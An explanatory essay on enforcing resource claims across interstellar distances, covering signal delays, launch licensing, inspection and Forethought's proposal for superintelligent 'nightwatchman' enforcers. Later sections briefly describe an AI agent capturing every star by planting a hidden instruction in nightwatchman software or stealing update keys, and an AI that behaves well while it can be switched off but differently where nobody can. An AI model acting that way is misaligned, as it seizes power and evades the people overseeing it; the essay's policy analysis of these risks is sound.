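A rule for dividing unclaimed resources works only if somebody can stop a claimant who breaks it. Governments on Earth mostly do this by punishing people afterwards, so a firm that seizes someone else's mine today can lose it in court next year. Punishment takes longer to reach a more distant firm, because news of the seizure can't travel faster than light and a force sent in response must travel slower than light.

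### Why punishment arrives too late

Suppose an AI-run firm in the Andromeda galaxy seizes a star that belongs to someone else, and the nearest enforcers are in our galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. The news takes 2.5 million years to reach them. If they immediately send a force at nine tenths of the speed of light, it arrives about 5.3 million years after the seizure. The table gives the delays for nearer places too, assuming the same speed for every trip to another star.

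| Where the breach happens | News reaches Earth after | A force from Earth arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | 4 to 24 minutes | 7 months to nearly 3 years, with today's rockets |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun | 4.25 years | 9 years |
| A star 1,000 light-years away | 1,000 years | 2,100 years |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 5.3 million years |

The signal time for Mars comes from The Space Review. *Is Interstellar travel to an exoplanet Possible?* (2013) gives 8.5 years as the round-trip time for a signal to Proxima Centauri. The delay for a force sent to Mars varies because Earth and Mars are closest only about every 26 months (Haqq-Misra, 2023, *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*).

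Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message traveling at the speed of light would take about 17 times as long to reach even the nearest star, Proxima Centauri. Nobody knows how quickly control weakens as delays grow longer.

The threat of a penalty nine years away can still work, because a firm that discounts the future by 3 per cent a year would give the penalty about 77 per cent of its full weight. Growth is the greater problem at the nearest stars. If the offender's equipment doubled every year, the enforcers would have to send enough to defeat an opponent 512 times as strong as the one they could see. At Andromeda's distance the threat fails, because even a firm that discounted the future by a thousandth of a per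 cent a year would give the penalty almost no weight.

Somebody would also have to supply the resources for the expedition. In the earlier example of a defence advantage, capturing one established colony used the entire output of 1,000 others. Every law-abiding neighbour would benefit from punishing the offender, but each would do better to strengthen its own defences and leave the fighting to someone else.

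Contracts fail for similar reasons. Forethought imagines that Earl, on Earth, agrees to run computers that produce as much pleasure as possible, which is what Andy in Andromeda values. In return, Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl. The two kinds of computer would probably look the same from a distance, so Earl could not easily check which kind Andy was running. Even if Earl learned that Andy had cheated, the news would be more than 2 million years old, and Earl would have kept his side of the agreement all that time. The news might take even longer to reach Andy's other trading partners.

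### Licensing and inspection near the Sun

Within the planets' orbits, signals take a few hours at most, so governments could learn of a breach in time to respond. They could also prevent many breaches, because for now everything that goes into space needs a rocket. The venture capital firm a16z counts only 14 organisations that successfully launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025, four of them American and six Chinese. A government could refuse to license a launch until inspectors had checked the cargo, especially for machines that can copy themselves.

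This control would weaken once mines in space built their own equipment, which would never pass through a launch site. If the mines still imported processors from Earth, inspectors could estimate the mines' size from the shipments. Once those imports stopped, somebody would have to inspect the mines themselves. According to Haqq-Misra, no state has yet tested its right under the Outer Space Treaty to visit another's installations. The treaty also requires states to disclose the nature, locations and results of their activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practical", which leaves them room to withhold whatever they consider sensitive.

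Inspections would have to keep pace with a mine's growth. Between yearly visits, a mine that doubled its equipment every year would end up with twice as much, while one that doubled it every month would end up with 4,096 times as much. Since a trip to an asteroid can take months or years, inspectors would probably need permanent instruments on the site.

Telescopes could help detect solar collectors, which turn much of the sunlight they absorb into heat that is visible in infrared. But a square collector one kilometre wide and one millimetre thick has a visible area of a million square metres face-on and only one square metre edge-on. An owner could also build on the far side of the Sun. Telescopes at several points around the Sun would solve both problems. Telling a growing swarm from a mine's power supply would be harder, though advocates of the three-stage scheme described earlier see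 only about a 20 per cent chance of anyone disguising a swarm this way, and they doubt it would work for long.

Governments already track satellites and debris in Earth orbit, but even there the Hoover Institution wants better sensors and new American licensing rules that would make operators share their satellites' positions consistently.

Inspectors would still have time to react to a hidden swarm. Suppose the swarm starts at one megawatt and they can't detect it until it reaches a gigawatt. They would miss the first ten doublings, but the swarm would need another 58 to capture all the Sun's light. That would take 58 years if it doubled every year, or just under five years if it doubled every month.

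A hidden launch is more worrying. In a little over five months, a one-gigawatt plant could produce enough energy to send one kilogram towards another star at half the speed of light, if no energy were wasted. Nobody knows whether a probe that small could carry machines able to build a new industry. If it could, inspectors would have to watch quite small power plants as well as giant ones.

### The nightwatchman proposal

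In August 2026 Forethought proposed sending every probe with a nightwatchman, a superintelligent system that would enforce a short list of universal rules: respect property, do not destroy the universe and do not create suffering on an astronomical scale. The name comes from Nozick's nightwatchman state, which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. A supplement to *AI 2040* had briefly mentioned the idea as a way to stop colonies from seizing others' resources.

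The rule about destroying the universe refers to events such as vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered physics would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle it reached. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that someone with the most advanced technology could trigger it deliberately. If it is possible, the danger grows with the number of star systems. If each of a billion systems had a one-in-a-million chance of trying, about 1,000 would try, and no punishment could follow.

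The scheme would work as follows.

1. **Departure.** Every probe leaving the solar system must carry a nightwatchman. Very slow probes and those without self-replicating machinery could be exempt, but nobody knows exactly which probes would be dangerous. A nightwatchman sent afterwards might be unable to catch or overpower the colony.
2. **Control of the colony.** The nightwatchman stays strong enough to defeat anyone else there. It watches industry grow and checks every new superintelligent AI, which must either share its goals or be unable to interfere with it.
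3. **Further launches.** No probe may leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman, so enforcement spreads as fast as settlement. The nightwatchman also blocks launches that break rules against racing.
4. **Daily enforcement.** The nightwatchman, or a delegate it trusts, audits how colonists use computers and other resources, and stops anything on the prohibited list.
5. **Contracts and taxes.** People at different stars may ask their nightwatchmen to enforce an agreement. The nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for things that benefit everyone, such as research or defence against aliens.
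6. **Updates.** Legitimate authorities can change the rules, for example after a universal vote or the discovery of a new danger.

Forethought does not specify the racing rules, but one possibility is a speed limit. Sandberg calculates that a group that uses half its mass as fuel reaches 86.6 per cent of the speed of light, so a limit at that speed would remove any reason to burn more mass to go faster. The rules would also have to limit the number of probes, or rivals could keep racing by sending more of them.

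Local enforcement would solve Earl's problem. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could inspect Andy's computers and make him keep his promise, while another did the same on Earth. *Timing relationships and resulting communications challenges in relativistic travel* (2023) concludes from the signal delays that interstellar probes must run themselves for nearly the whole trip. Local enforcement is therefore also the only kind that suits them.

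Updates would still be slow. If voters in Andromeda took part in a universal vote, their ballots would take 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and the result would take as long to return. Eventually the expansion of the universe would stop messages from reaching the most distant colonies. Forethought expects that few updates about physical dangers will be needed, because scientists would probably have discovered most of them before the first probes left.

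The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers had reached every star they could, and ideally not until galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other. By then, a disaster in one galaxy could not spread to the rest. Forethought accepts that this would leave nobody to prevent cruelty in the isolated galaxies, where most people who ever live might be.

### Permanent rules, shared flaws and surveillance

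Forethought calls the scheme a lock-in event. Rules that were too broad and too hard to change could stop moral progress everywhere. Hostile colonists would get around rules that were too narrow and rewrite rules that were too easy to change. Forethought proposes delaying a final version until people have thought about it carefully. It also argues that alternatives, such as a single wise AI that makes every important decision at every star, could lock in far more.

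Even a short list may be hard to write. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, readers of the AI Futures Project noted that its supplement says advanced AI may have to work out exactly what counts as torture or slavery. A mathematical proof could show that a nightwatchman's software follows its specification, but not that the specification describes suffering correctly.

A flaw shared by every nightwatchman would be more dangerous than a bad rule, because each one could overpower its colony. Forethought suggests using several different designs, but this increases the chance that at least one is faulty. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, using a single design means a 1 per cent chance that enforcement fails everywhere. With 100 independent designs, each used in 1 per cent of colonies, there is a 63 per cent chance that enforcement fails somewhere, though probably in only a few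 per cent of colonies. Using many designs therefore helps against theft and cruelty, which stay local, but makes things worse if a single colony can destroy the universe.

Forethought asks for reliability so high that the expected number of failures, across every civilisation and the whole future, is far below one. If 20 billion galaxies each had 100 million settled stars, keeping that number to 0.01 would require a failure rate per star of one in 200 billion billion. Backups, error correction and mathematically verified software might help, but no trial could confirm a rate that low.

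A nightwatchman would also need extensive surveillance to detect superweapons, unauthorised spacecraft and attempts to block its surveillance, which could mean watching every large industrial site. Some people would think this made the future less worth having, whatever it prevented. Forethought replies that the strictest checks could apply only to the worst dangers, since a few people avoiding their taxes would not be catastrophic.

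That reply assumes the nightwatchman never uses what it sees for anything else. Forethought would not trust any present government with such power, since tools for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects engineers will eventually be able to build AI that provably keeps to a narrow task, and says it would probably oppose its own scheme if they could not. That condition is reasonable, but someone has to judge whether engineers have met it, and a country or firm in a hurry to launch would want to conclude that they have.

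### Who writes the rules

The scheme would stop a colony from capturing other stars by speed or force, but it would also protect whatever division of resources existed when the probes left. Suppose one AI-run firm has claims to 90 per cent of the reachable stars and everyone else shares the rest. The nightwatchmen would stop the firm from taking the small holders' stars, but they would also stop anyone from later taking back some of the firm's. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* raises a similar fear, that property rights in space would make the inequality of one decade permanent.

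The nightwatchmen could enforce a fairer division just as well. They could keep settlers out of regions reserved for later release, end claims on a fixed date or collect rent from holders too distant for any tax office to reach. Most of the rules in the previous section become very difficult to enforce once probes leave. Nightwatchmen would keep them enforceable, so the choice of rules before departure would matter even more.

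Capture would then depend less on winning stars than on controlling the rules. An AI agent racing for stars would have to win them one at a time, but it could gain the strongest force at every star at once by planting a hidden instruction in the nightwatchman's software or stealing the keys that authorise updates. An AI-run firm should therefore not build the nightwatchmen that supervise its own probes. Rival governments would need to check the design together before launch, while they could still stop it.

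Voting on updates is also open to abuse. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) warn that if every AI had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could create the most voters. They suggest capping the AIs' share of the vote, limiting how fast AIs reproduce, or putting some decisions beyond ordinary lawmaking. The nightwatchmen would also have to enforce any such safeguard from the start.

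Goldstein and Salib doubt that people in a liberal society would ever agree to a single dominant institution backed by AI. Democracies promise the losers of each vote another chance, and a permanent enforcer would break that promise. They are arguing against an institution built to preserve particular values, but a nightwatchman with a long list of rules would be much the same. They prefer many levels of government, with weaker demands at the levels that cover more territory. A planet would mostly govern itself, while large regions would share a few basic rules for peaceful relations.

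They also worry less about first possession, because trade can undo an unequal start. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today, and governments can break up firms that grow too powerful. But American courts could reach Standard Oil, while nobody could break up a firm that held Andromeda unless an enforcer was already there. Customers could also replace oil with other fuels, but nothing can replace energy and matter in general.

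### Local self-government and central authority

Without nightwatchmen, a defence advantage would let the people or AI agents at each star govern themselves. No single flaw or stolen key could then affect every colony. However, local rule would preserve an unfair first division of the stars about as well as nightwatchmen would, and without any way to change it by vote. Forethought also raises the danger of preserving an unfair division in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*.

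*Celestial Anarchy*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, argues that private enforcement has sustained property rights on Earth where no government did, and could do so in space. Maine lobster crews, for example, enforce their claims by cutting intruders' traps. Such arrangements usually depend on neighbours who notice a breach quickly and expect to deal with each other again. Mining firms around the Sun could meet both conditions, but owners in different galaxies could not.

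Local rule may also be harsh. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015) asks whether isolated colonies founded as liberal democracies would stay that way, and whether outsiders should intervene if they did not. *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (Haqq-Misra, 2026) reports one scholar's view that the first permanent settlements will almost inevitably be authoritarian in practice. It proposes shared technical standards, modelled on the international telecommunication and postal unions, and leaves each settlement's politics alone. These standards could help neighbours survive together, but they could not stop a settlement from mistreating its own people, and at a star run by one AI agent there might be nobody to revolt.

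The risk of local rule depends partly on whether physics allows one colony to destroy the others. If it doesn't, the case for nightwatchmen rests on preventing cruelty and the waste from racing for resources, and the evidence that this waste would be ruinous is weak. If it does, local freedom would endanger everyone, and a mistake could leave no voters alive to correct it through elections.

Haqq-Misra expects the major space powers to resist any new body with jurisdiction over them, as several countries have resisted the International Seabed Authority. If they did accept a single central authority, it could govern the solar system with message delays of hours, but at other stars it could act in time only through something already there. If nightwatchmen readily accepted orders from Earth, they would in effect be the authority's police, giving it all the power that makes a single ruler dangerous.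 Nightwatchmen that refused all orders would avoid that danger but could never correct a bad rule.

A reader commenting on Forethought's proposal suggested expanding in smaller steps before anyone leaves, to learn from each one. Governments would let each person's resources grow tenfold, see what went wrong, and then allow another tenfold increase. Going from today's energy use to an equal share of the Sun's output would take about 13 steps. Along the way, governments could test nightwatchmen on mines and solar collectors that inspectors could still reach. These trials would reveal many ordinary faults, but a nightwatchman that behaved well while people could switch it off might behave differently at a star where nobody could.
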